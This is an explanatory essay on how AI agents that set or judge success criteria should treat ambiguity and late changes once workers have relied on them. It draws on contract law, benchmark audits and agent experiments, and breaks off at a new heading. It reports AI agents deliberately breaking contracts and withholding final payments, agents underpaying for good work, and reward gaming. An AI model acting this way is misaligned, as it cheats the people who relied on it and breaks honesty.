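# How AI agents should handle unclear or changed success criteria after others have relied on them

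## Success criteria that others have already acted on

A success criterion is a stated condition that determines whether someone accepts a piece of work, a contract pays out or a candidate passes a test. People plan around these conditions. A freelancer turns down other jobs to meet one, and a trader buys a contract because of how its terms define winning. If the condition later proves unclear, or the person responsible for it wants something different, they have already spent time or money they cannot get back. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act through software tools, have begun to set and apply such conditions. There is an old legal and moral literature on what to do when a condition proves unclear or changes after others have acted on it, but very little direct evidence on how AI agents should handle this.

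The administrator is the agent that announces the criteria, applies them, or does both. It acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. The performer, which may be a person or another agent, does the work, makes the trades or sits the test. Reliance means doing something, or giving something up, because of what the criteria required, and anyone who has done this is a relying party. Relying parties often include people other than the performers, such as a subcontractor the performer hired or a worker who read the announcement, judged the standard too high and took a different job.

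Agents hold the administrator's role today in a few small markets and in experiments. On the marketplace RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, the hirer, who may be an agent, defines the task and the proof of completion, checks what comes back and releases the money from escrow (RentAHuman, *Hire humans for any task*). However, only 72 of the 779 listings that one researcher examined carried an agent or bot label (Pérez Colomé, *Hire a human*, 2026). *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market where AI agents judge one another's work and decide the pay. Texas has used an automated engine to score written exam answers since December 2023, although state officials distinguish it from generative AI (Bot Mutiny, *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading*, 2026). In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay if a given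 event happens. UMA, whose system resolves questions for the exchange Polymarket, has tried out a bot that recommends outcomes (UMA, 2025). *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested groups of language models on past questions from the exchange Kalshi.

### The photo-labelling job

An agent offers $2,000 for labelling 1,000 photos with five labels each, "at least 95% accurate". A worker takes the job, spends 60 hours on it and delivers 5,000 labels. The worker values their time at $20 an hour, so those hours are worth $1,200 to them.

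Of the 5,000 labels, 4,850 (97%) are right. The 150 mistakes fall in 120 different photos, so only 880 photos (88%) have every label right. The work passes if "accurate" describes labels, since up to 250 could be wrong, but fails if it describes photos, since only 50 could contain a mistake. The principal now prefers the per-photo reading, which would leave the worker $1,200 behind instead of $800 ahead.

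The readings lie much further apart than the shared figure of 95% suggests. Suppose that each label is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A photo then has all five labels right with probability *p*⁵. A worker who got exactly 95% of labels right would, on average, deliver only about 77% of photos without a mistake, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.774. Getting 95% of photos entirely right takes a *p* of about 0.99, the fifth root of 0.95. So the per-photo reading tolerates roughly one wrong label in a hundred, where the per-label reading tolerates one in twenty. (At this worker's 97% the formula predicts 86% of photos. The actual figure is a little higher because the mistakes bunch together more than chance alone would produce.)

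Either reading could be reasonable, depending on how the buyer uses the labels. A team that trains a separate image classifier on each label loses little when one label in a photo is wrong, but a shop that shows customers all five labels together may have no use for a photo with even one wrong label.

### One edit, four moments

A task of this kind has four stages: announcement, reliance, performance and judgement. Suppose the principal wants to add to the criteria that a photo counts as accurate only if all five of its labels are right. The effect of the same edit on the worker depends almost entirely on when the principal makes it.

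| When the principal adds the sentence | What the worker has spent by then | What the worker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Nothing | Price the job at the stricter standard, or ignore it |
| After the announcement, before labelling starts | Perhaps other work turned down | Ask for more money, plan a second check of each photo, withdraw |
| Halfway through the labelling | 30 hours, worth $600 | Recheck the finished photos, renegotiate, stop |
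| At judgement | 60 hours, worth $1,200 | Object |

A success criterion guides the work and later determines who gets the money. Changing it before the labelling starts affects both, but changing it once the work is being judged cannot improve the labels. It can only move $2,000 from the worker to the principal, who already has the files. A principal can therefore be entitled to want the stricter standard, and to use it in the next posting, and still face a serious objection to applying it to this job.

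In real cases, the stages are less separate. People can start relying on criteria within minutes of an announcement, long before anyone formally accepts a job. In a prediction market, people keep trading while the event unfolds, so the same edit to the criteria reaches some traders before they have put money in and others weeks after.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, gaps and plain errors

A criterion is ambiguous when it can be read in two or more ways. "At least 95% accurate" could apply to labels or to photos, and under either reading it is clear whether the work meets the criterion.

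Criteria can also be vague, with clear cases on either side and borderline cases between them, but no sharp line. "Label only the photos that are reasonably sharp" is vague, and choosing between two readings would not fix it. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a costly example in which the contract called for a "permanent" peace, the parties reached an interim agreement, and traders disagreed over whether that was permanent enough.

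A gap is a situation that the criteria do not cover. For example, anyone who finishes a coding test within two hours is supposed to pass, but the test server goes down for twenty minutes in the middle. The rule is clear, but it does not cover outages.

In a plain error, the criterion is clearly worded but wrong, as when an agent types "at least 9.5% accurate" but means 95%. Nearly everybody can see that mistake, so a worker who delivered labels that were 10% accurate could hardly claim to have relied on the figure in good faith. Other errors can't be seen from outside, such as an exam answer key that lists the wrong option for question 12. The protection a relying party can fairly ask for depends partly on how easily they could have noticed the fault, so it helps to identify the kind of fault before choosing a remedy.

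AI researchers more often speak of underspecification, which differs slightly from ambiguity. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a lack of information. A request is underspecified when its words and the available context together do not single out what the user wants. If the agent in the photo job had attached a sample scoring sheet that counted right and wrong labels one by one, the phrase "95% accurate" would still be ambiguous on its own, but the posting as a whole would not be underspecified. An administrator that looks only at the disputed sentence can therefore find a problem that the rest of the posting has already solved. It can also miss a problem, because a phrase may look clear even though nothing in the posting establishes what it is a percentage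 of.

### Clarification and revision

A clarification states what a criterion already meant, while a revision changes what it requires. A revision can be prospective, applying only to later conduct, or retroactive, applying to past conduct. This distinction doesn't arise for a genuine clarification, because the requirement it describes was there all along.

As a rough check, a message from the administrator revises a criterion rather than clarifies it, whatever the administrator calls it, if some work that met the criterion as announced would fail after the message, or the reverse. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% is a revision by this check. Even if the change is kindly meant, a worker who passed up the job because 95% looked too hard has some grounds for complaint. By contrast, if the posting gave the file count as 1,000 and that number included the screenshots in the folder, telling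 a worker who asks that "photos" includes the screenshots is a clarification.

When a criterion is truly ambiguous, checking whether the work met it as announced gives no clear answer, because the parties disagree about what it meant. The principal can sincerely say that "accurate" always meant the per-photo rule, and the worker can sincerely call that a new rule. It helps to separate three things the principal is likely to confuse: what it had in mind when it approved the posting, what a reader of the posting would have understood, and what it wants now that the results are in. The last is poor evidence of the other two. If the principal learns that the work scores 97% under one way of counting and 88% under another, and only then chooses the second, the agent learns what the principal wants now but very little about what the words meant when the worker read them. A scoring sheet or an earlier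 job under the same wording would be better evidence of that meaning.

### The administrator's double duty

In the photo case, the agent acts for the principal, but it also invited a stranger to spend 60 hours working from a sentence it published. Because the worker took that sentence seriously, the principal got the labels without having to supervise the worker or negotiate every photo. The case would be easy if the agent owed something only to its principal, since the principal wants the stricter reading, the words allow it, and rejecting the work saves $2,000. A neutral judge would face the more familiar difficulty of deciding what the words meant.

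Human administrators have long worked under this arrangement. In a traditional building project, an architect certifies how much of the builder's work deserves payment. The architect works for the owner and has no contract with the builder, as the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, observed in *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974). Mondaq's introduction to the role describes contract administrators as the owner's agent in some tasks and bound to act impartially between owner and builder in others. English courts once thought these two positions so hard to combine that they treated the certifying architect as a kind of arbitrator, whom the owner could not sue for negligence. The Lords rejected that view in the same case, and Estates Gazette explains that, under the ruling, an architect can owe the owner a duty of care while also having a duty to treat the builder fairly.

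The judges did not quite agree on what this fairness requires. In the summary of *Sutcliffe v Thackrah and Others*, Lord Reid spoke of acting in a fair and unbiased manner, while Viscount Dilhorne thought an honest exercise of professional skill and judgement was enough. Under either standard, the architect may decide for the owner, but may not choose the owner's reading because the owner is paying. Applied to the photo job, either standard would let the agent reject the work if the per-photo reading is the better one, but not merely because the principal has come to prefer that reading.

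The parallel is limited because the owner and builder have usually signed a contract that gives the architect the job of certifying, whereas a worker who answers an agent's posting may not have agreed to let the agent judge the work. An architect can also be sued, but an agent has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary on RentAHuman, asks whether the developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform is answerable to an unpaid worker.

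Safeguards based only on the user's wishes do not cover the second duty. She and colleagues propose a check that blocks an agent's action unless its justification can be traced to the user's request, the documentation of the tools or the earlier steps of the task. When a request is underspecified, the agent goes back to the user. In the photo job, the agent could ask the user, be told "per photo", and reject the work. The rejection would be traceable to the user's answer, but the worker would still have the same complaint. The framework can take in further sources of context, so a designer could add the posting that the worker saw. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) includes a test case with a starker conflict. A company wants an agent to recommend starting pay for 20 content reviewers, and the draft sets probation pay at 2,180 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320.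 In that case a statute marks the point at which the agent has to stop serving the principal, but no statute defines "95% accurate".

In the *Diagon* experiment, agents judged work that they also paid for. Each agent received tasks from a principal, posted them, chose a contractor from sealed bids and inspected the result. It then paid between half and all of the winning bid and kept the rest. Of the work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on the underlying benchmark, which the paying agents could not see, 14% earned less than 95% of the agreed price. For work that scored above zero but below 0.5, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16). These figures cannot separate self-interest from honest misjudgement. They are also weak evidence of how often a stronger model would underpay, because the agents ran on small, cheap models. Instructing the agents to be honest or collaborative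 did not consistently reduce the problem. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to finish richer (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that in a market where past conduct is remembered, the duty to the performer may cost the principal less than it seems to when a single $2,000 payment is at stake.

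## Writing criteria and checking them before anyone starts

The dispute over the photo labels would not have arisen if the agent had added "per label" or "per photo" before posting the job, when the change would have harmed nobody. Careful drafting can prevent many of the likely disputes, though not every possible one. Audits of the tests researchers use to measure AI agents show in some detail which disputes are likely.

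### Why criteria are always incomplete

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an offer to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The offer is incomplete, though it looks finished, because it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Neither party would expect delivery in the first case or payment in the second.

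Their survey of the economic and legal literature gives several reasons for such omissions. People fail to foresee some situations and decide that others aren't worth the time to write a term. They leave out some conditions because nobody could describe them unambiguously or verify them afterwards at a reasonable cost. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, since they may expect to renegotiate once they know more or to let a court fill the gap with better information. One party may also keep quiet about a known problem because raising it would weaken their bargaining position.

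Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to people who specify goals for AI systems. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. An agent that writes criteria for others is in much the same position. A language model can draft forty clauses in seconds, but the performer still has to read them, and adding clauses doesn't make an unobservable condition checkable.

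Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. A buyer of peas, for example, does not have to write that they must be edible. An agent that posts a job to strangers in several countries, or to other AI agents, probably shares less of that background with its readers, so it should write more of it down.

### What to write down

A criterion should start with the measure, its unit and the total it is a share of. "At least 95% accurate" gives neither the unit nor the total. The criterion should also include the required format. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tell test designers to state every assumption that the grading program makes about the form of an answer. In one mathematics dataset they mention, the grader expects each answer to begin with the word "Answer:", so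 a correct answer without that word could fail.

Some conditions need judgement, so the criteria should also name who decides whether they are met. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent and wants good hotels. When they sign, both sides agree on a particular model and prompt to rate the hotels. The system records each rating, so asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence returns the same answer. Otherwise, whoever controls the payment could keep trying reviewers until one gave the verdict they wanted.

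The criteria should also include a sentence on each situation that is likely enough or serious enough to need one. In the photo job, some files may not open, some pictures may fit none of the labels, and the worker may fall ill halfway. Whoever writes the posting should explain how each of these affects the count, the deadline and the pay. They can also name someone to decide anything the posting doesn't cover.

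With a version number, anyone can later check which text a worker read. It should also cover attachments, such as a labelling guide or a scoring script, because criteria can change even when nobody edits their text. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate computers, had broken because the live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

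Finally, the criteria should include a clause on how and when the terms may change. For instance, the client could be free to revise them until somebody accepts the job, and afterwards only with that person's agreement. The law limits how much power a party can reserve to change the terms, but even a modest clause lets a worker know, when setting a price, how long the standard will last.

### What auditors found in coding tests

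A coding benchmark resembles a large collection of posted jobs. In SWE-bench and its successors, each task gives an AI agent a software project and a description of a problem, usually one that a user reported. The agent changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies tests that the agent cannot see. The description is therefore the announced criterion, and the hidden tests are the applied one. Audits show how often the two differ, although an agent loses only a score when they do, while a worker could lose wages.

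OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 tasks that experts had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve 138 of them over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the review covered only tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%.

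OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter compared instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators then ran code and inspected each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1% of the public tasks) to be broken. OpenAI summarises the result as about 30%.

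OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** reject correct work over details that the description never fixed. In the Verified task pylint-4551, a user wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit whole requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer. The original change behind sympy-18199, another Verified task, fixed three problems in a function for modular arithmetic. The description mentions one of them, but the tests check all three.
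- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete work through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes one from the forum software NodeBB. Users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address anyway.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests. One Pro task, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to the OpenLibrary project, specified one space at the start of a line where the tests required two. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

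In the Verified audit, 35.5% of the 138 tasks had overly strict tests and 18.8% had tests for functionality that wasn't in the task description. Low coverage hurts the principal, who pays for unfinished work, while the other three faults hurt the performer. Rejecting the photo labels under the per-photo rule would be like applying an overly strict test, since the work met a fair reading of the posting.

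These faults arose because the engineers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to define success for someone unfamiliar with the work. An agent that builds its acceptance check from a single good example of finished work risks the same mistake.

The counts depend heavily on what an auditor treats as a fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. In 247 of those, the main fault was in the grading software or its environment. Unstated requirements and contradictions between the description and the tests accounted for 156, about 21% of the benchmark.

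Similar problems also occur well beyond coding. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment. In one example, the instruction is to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that isn't named in the instruction. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, which suggests that some of the reported faults were not real. The agent also missed some faults. It fully identified 14 of the 21 issues that one benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed.

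### Checks to run before posting

The check that takes the least effort is to ask whether every correct solution would pass the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) applies this question to solutions that competent developers might write if they knew the project and the task description but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Two language models from different companies answer it for each task. They list everything the tests require, mark what the description leaves open, and describe a reasonable solution that would fail. A task counts as faulty only if both models answer no.

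On tasks with known answers, the two models together caught 89% of those whose tests human auditors had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. One of the models wrongly flagged 18% when it worked alone, so adding the other reduced false alarms. The pair flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged Verified tests and regraded 2,186 submissions that had failed, and 61% of them passed. Some of those probably passed because the loosening went too far, since 29% of failed submissions also passed when the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, but that is still far below 61%.

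For the photo job, the agent could ask a second model to describe a delivery that a competent worker would think acceptable but the principal might reject. A useful answer would be a set of labels with 150 mistakes scattered over 120 photos.

Another check is to see whether an empty submission passes. Zhu and colleagues tried this on tau-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. The designers had included requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, the grader checked only that the booking database had not changed, so an agent that did nothing passed.

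The checklist this example comes from separates two conditions. An agent should be able to succeed at a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should report success only when the agent has succeeded. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

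Having an outsider try the task takes more work but tests the wording itself. After Dan and colleagues edited an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. For the photo job, somebody could label twenty photos using only the posting, and the agent could score the result before offering the other 980.

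Such a trial needs cases where the readings give different results. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. One task's official tests checked the program's initial state only with automatic scrolling switched on, where two readings of the instructions gave the same result. Every attempt examined passed, and the ambiguity stayed hidden. Twenty perfectly labelled photos would also pass under both the per-label and the per-photo rule, so the agent should deliberately include a few labelling mistakes.

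### How much can go unsaid

Spelling everything out has drawbacks, particularly in a test. Suppose an examiner asks an agent to write a small program that keeps old versions of files. The program obviously should not overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, but if the examiner says so, they won't learn whether the agent would have thought of it. A test that lists every such point mostly measures obedience. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticizes "requirements inflation", meaning long lists of details about the original solution that no test checks.

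OpenAI's audit gave its AI investigators access to each project's code so that they could distinguish true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code and conventions would resolve. People writing criteria can use the same distinction. They can leave a requirement unstated if a careful reader with the performer's materials would work it out, such as the project's usual type of error message. The name `get_annotation` needed to be stated because a reader could not have worked it out from those materials. Dan and colleagues' rule for such cases is to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks but leave out how the original solution achieves it.

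A high pass rate does not prove that a requirement could be inferred from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Similarly, a worker who has done five jobs for the same client may know what the client means by "accurate", while a newcomer has only the job posting to go on.

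There is also less reason to leave criteria unstated in paid work. An examiner learns something from what a candidate leaves out, but a buyer of photo labels gains nothing from making the worker guess what the criteria are.

### Clear terms that agents still break

Writing precise criteria does not ensure that anyone follows them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which two AI agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language and then carry it out. In the main version, a caterer sells pizza, pasta and soup to a customer over eleven weeks that alternate between payment and production. Six environments differ in the customer's tastes, the caterer's starting money and how much chance affects ingredient prices, spoilage and deliveries. Only the caterer sees these chance events. Claude Opus 5, Gemini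 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, with instructions to maximise their own utility, which was profit for the caterer and the value of the food plus any leftover money for the customer.

The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. None of the contracts contained a contingency clause, such as one that carries a missed delivery over to the next week or deducts it from the next payment. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that left both sides better off than no deal. The researchers calculated that contingency clauses could have raised the gains without making the contracts harder to keep. Agents included such clauses when prompted, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or more likely to hold. Reminding an agent to cover contingencies therefore does not guarantee that it will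 choose the useful ones.

To study performance separately, Sajja and Zimmermann generated 180 contracts and ran 4,860 games against programmed partners. Against the partners that honoured the contract for as long as the AI agent did, the agents broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived. Unclear or impossible terms do not explain these breaches, because the contracts were precise enough to translate into formulas and breaches remained common even when a willing party had a 95% chance of fulfilling the terms. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'.

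Before making that last payment, the customer is in nearly the same position as the agent in the photo job, which has the files while the worker waits for $2,000.

Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the researchers told the agents not to break a contract first, or gave them incentives such as repeated dealings with the same partner. Utility also fell. With both the prohibition and the incentives in place, customers' utility dropped to roughly that of a program that keeps its contracts, so they mainly lost what they had been gaining from breaches. Suppliers ended up well below that program, which suggests a real loss, since the program showed that a supplier could comply and earn more. The agents could not talk or renegotiate after signing, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have asked for a change instead of breaking the contract.

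### What machine enforcement can guarantee

Instructions reduced breaches in ContractSim but did not end them. Proof-carrying contracts aim to make breaches impossible. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the parties write their clauses in a formal language, and the working agent runs inside a sealed environment. Before each payment, booking or message, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the clauses will hold throughout the action. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking is easy, so the agent does the work that may be hard, which is finding the proof.

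In their travel example, the agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The system holds a separate €300 fee and pays it to the agency when the agent proves that the three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. The family cannot refuse this payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back. A customer in this system could not do what GPT-5.6 Sol did with the final payment.

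The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but it depends on the checking program, the agent's isolation and the accuracy of the system's information about the outside world. If a hotel confirms a family's room and then gives it away, the family has nowhere to sleep even though the proof was correct.

The system also cannot establish that the clauses express what the parties wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every step passes the check and the trip is useless. For the photo job, the system would enforce "4,750 correct labels" as reliably as "950 fully correct photos". Writing the clause formally would at least force somebody to choose between them. To guard against the wrong choice, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest adding an agent that looks for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but seem unintended,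 and shows them to the parties before anyone signs. They have not tested this, though it needs no formal proofs and would suit an ordinary job posting. The principal in the photo job could have answered one question in seconds: "This wording would accept 4,850 correct labels with mistakes in 120 photos. Is that what you want?"

### The photo job, rewritten

Suppose the principal says yes. The agent could then post this:

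> **Version 1, 2 March.** The job is to give each of the 1,000 attached photos five labels from the attached guide, 5,000 in all. We pay $2,000 if at least 95% of the labels are correct. We count every label separately, so a photo with one wrong label still adds four correct ones. A blank counts as wrong. If all the photos open, 4,750 correct labels pass and 4,749 fail. If a photo will not open and you tell us before you deliver, we leave its five labels out of the count once the reviewer confirms the problem. The reviewer named in the guide checks every label against it and sends you a list of mistakes within seven days of delivery. You then have seven days to contest any of them, and the second reviewer named in the guide decides. We may change these terms until you accept the job. After that, version 1 and the guide as attached today apply to your work unless we both agree to a change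 in writing.

The worker's 4,850 correct labels would pass. If the principal had answered no, the agent would have written that a photo counts as correct only when all five of its labels are correct, and that payment requires 950 correct photos. The same delivery would then fail, because only 880 of its photos were correct, but the worker would have known the standard before starting.

The do-nothing check shows why the third paragraph requires the reviewer's confirmation. Without it, a worker could report that none of the 1,000 photos would open, deliver nothing and give the agent a score of zero out of zero. The wording allows only one way to count, but it doesn't determine how to label every photo. The guide still has to explain whether a bar stool is a "chair", and the reviewer has to decide any cases it doesn't cover.

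## Finding out who has relied on the criteria

Even the rewritten posting can be unclear. Suppose the agent notices, two weeks after posting it, that the labelling guide never says whether a bar stool is a "chair". If nobody has opened the posting, the agent can add a line to the guide. But if a worker has already labelled 400 photos, the same line could turn correct labels into wrong ones. The agent should ask four questions before deciding what to do.

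To find out who saw the criteria, the agent can start with its own records of who opened the posting, which version they read and who accepted. Some people won't appear in those records, such as a friend the worker hired to check the labels.

Someone has relied on the criteria if they did something they would not have done without them. Sixty hours a worker spent on photos to meet the criteria count, but a software subscription the worker already had does not. The agent usually has to ask what the worker did. Dated files and receipts are better evidence than memory, since a worker with money at stake has a reason to exaggerate.

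It matters whether relying on the posting in that way was reasonable and whether the administrator should have foreseen it. The posting invited people to label the photos, but the agent could not have expected someone to resign from a salaried post for one $2,000 job.

The agent should find out whether people can undo what they did because of the criteria. A worker who turned down another job this morning may still be able to take it. Someone who spent 30 hours labelling can't get that time back, although the finished labels may still be useful under a new rule.

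An agent that gets no answers should not conclude that nobody has relied on the posting. People can act on an offer, and even accept it, without telling anyone.

### When reliance binds in law

The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. A customer used the ball as directed, fell ill and sued. The England and Wales Court of Appeal held in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892) that the company had to pay. The advertisement was an offer to the whole world, and anyone who met its conditions accepted it. The customer did not have to notify the company first, just as nobody writes to the owner of a lost dog before looking for it. She had also given something in return, because she went to some inconvenience at the company's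 request and because use of the ball helped its sales.

The company argued that its advertisement was too vague to be binding because it set no time limit for catching the disease. Lord Justice Lindley thought the protection lasted for a reasonable time after use, while Lord Justice Bowen thought it lasted only during use. The customer won under either reading because she fell ill while still using the ball. So an unclear criterion can still bind the person who announced it. In the photo job, though, who wins depends on which reading is chosen.

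Bowen described such an offer as open until the company retracted it. Under that rule alone, a principal could withdraw the photo job after 59 hours of labelling. Section 45 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US contract law, addresses this problem. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) 25, 45 and 87*, the rule covers offers that people accept by doing the work, not by promising to do it. Once someone begins the work, the offeror can no longer withdraw, but owes payment only if that person completes the work on the offer's terms. A worker who has labelled 500 photos can therefore finish under the posted criteria.

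Many postings also let a worker accept by promising to do the work, for instance by clicking "accept", which binds both sides to a contract immediately. If the offer doesn't make clear how to accept, section 32 (reproduced in Davis, *Contracts in United States Common Law*) lets the worker accept either by promising or by doing the work.

Preparing to work is different from beginning it. In *Knight v. Seattle-First National Bank* (1979), a Washington Court of Appeals case, a bank had foreclosed on a couple's land and offered to sell it back for about $22,000 if they could get a rival buyer to withdraw. The bank then sold the land to someone else. The couple's lawyer had written to the rival, and the couple later sued, but the court treated both steps as mere preparation. It considered how clearly their conduct related to the offer, how substantial it was and whether it could benefit the bank.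 On that approach, a labeller has begun the work after labelling twenty photos, but not after only buying a larger monitor for it.

Preparation can still count under section 87(2), which makes an offer binding, as far as justice requires, if the offeror should have expected it to cause substantial reliance before acceptance. Building contractors often face the problem of relying on an offer before they accept it. In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co*, a paving company refused to honour a bid that a contractor had relied on. A labelling firm that quotes its own client a price based on an agent's posting is in a similar position.

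Promises can also bind without a bargain. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s, a widow left her home and moved about sixty miles because her brother-in-law had offered her somewhere to raise her family. When he turned her out, the court rejected her claim because he had promised only a gift. Section 90, set out in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, would now give her a much better case. Under that section, a promise binds if the promisor should reasonably expect the promisee or a third person to act or hold back because of it, if one of them does, and if only enforcement can avoid injustice. Because the section covers third persons, it could help the friend who checks the labels. Courts also consider how reasonable, definite and substantial the reliance was, and they may award less than was promised.

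People can rely on conduct as well as words. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a woman built a house on her parents' land for about $200,000 after years of family talk about leaving the land to the children. Her father agreed to the site and did much of the building. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the trial judge had considered the parents' general statements but not their actions. Similarly, an agent that approves the first 200 photos by counting individual labels gives the worker a reason to expect the same method for the rest.

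English courts use promissory estoppel more narrowly, mainly to stop people from enforcing rights they had promised not to enforce. A worker in England would usually do better to argue that the posting had become a contract.

### What the worker stands to lose

*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguishes three interests that a court might protect when someone breaks a promise. The restitution interest is the value that the relying party has given the promisor. The reliance interest is what it would take to put the relying party back where they were before the promise. The expectation interest is what it would take to put them where they would have been if the promisor had kept the promise.

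The table applies these to the photo job, assuming that the per-label reading is correct, the worker delivers everything at the end, and the principal would have paid $1,500 elsewhere for labels of the same quality. As before, the worker's time is worth $20 an hour.

| Interest | Principal cancels before labelling starts | Principal cancels halfway, with nothing delivered | Principal refuses to pay after delivery |
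|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | $0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Reliance | $0 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Expectation | $800 | $1,400 | $2,000 |

The expectation figure halfway through is the $2,000 price minus the $600 of time the worker no longer has to spend. Restitution exceeds reliance after delivery because the labels are worth more to the principal than the time was to the worker. Fuller and Perdue mention a similar case, in which a builder recovered more than he had spent because he had made unusually good deals with his subcontractors.

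Reliance also includes opportunities that people give up. Suppose the worker had turned down another 60-hour job paying $1,500 and could not get it back. That job would have paid $300 more than the worker's own valuation of those hours, so each reliance figure rises by $300. Adding the whole $1,500 would be wrong because the worker could not have spent the same hours on both jobs. Fuller and Perdue leave open whether courts should compensate for such lost opportunities.

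"The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages" ranks restitution as the strongest claim, followed by reliance and then expectation. The argument draws on Aristotle, who saw justice as keeping a balance between people. If one person loses a unit and another gains it, the gap between them is two units. After delivery, the unpaid worker is $1,200 worse off and the principal has $1,500 of labels, so the gap is $2,700. Expectation is harder to justify because it "compensates" people for losing something they never had.

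If the per-photo reading is correct, the worker has no expectation claim because the work failed the criterion. But the worker has still lost $1,200, partly because of the administrator's careless wording, and the principal may still have usable labels. An agent should therefore record the expectation claim, the worker's loss, and the value of the labels to the principal before anyone decides on a remedy.

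### Whether a warning is enough

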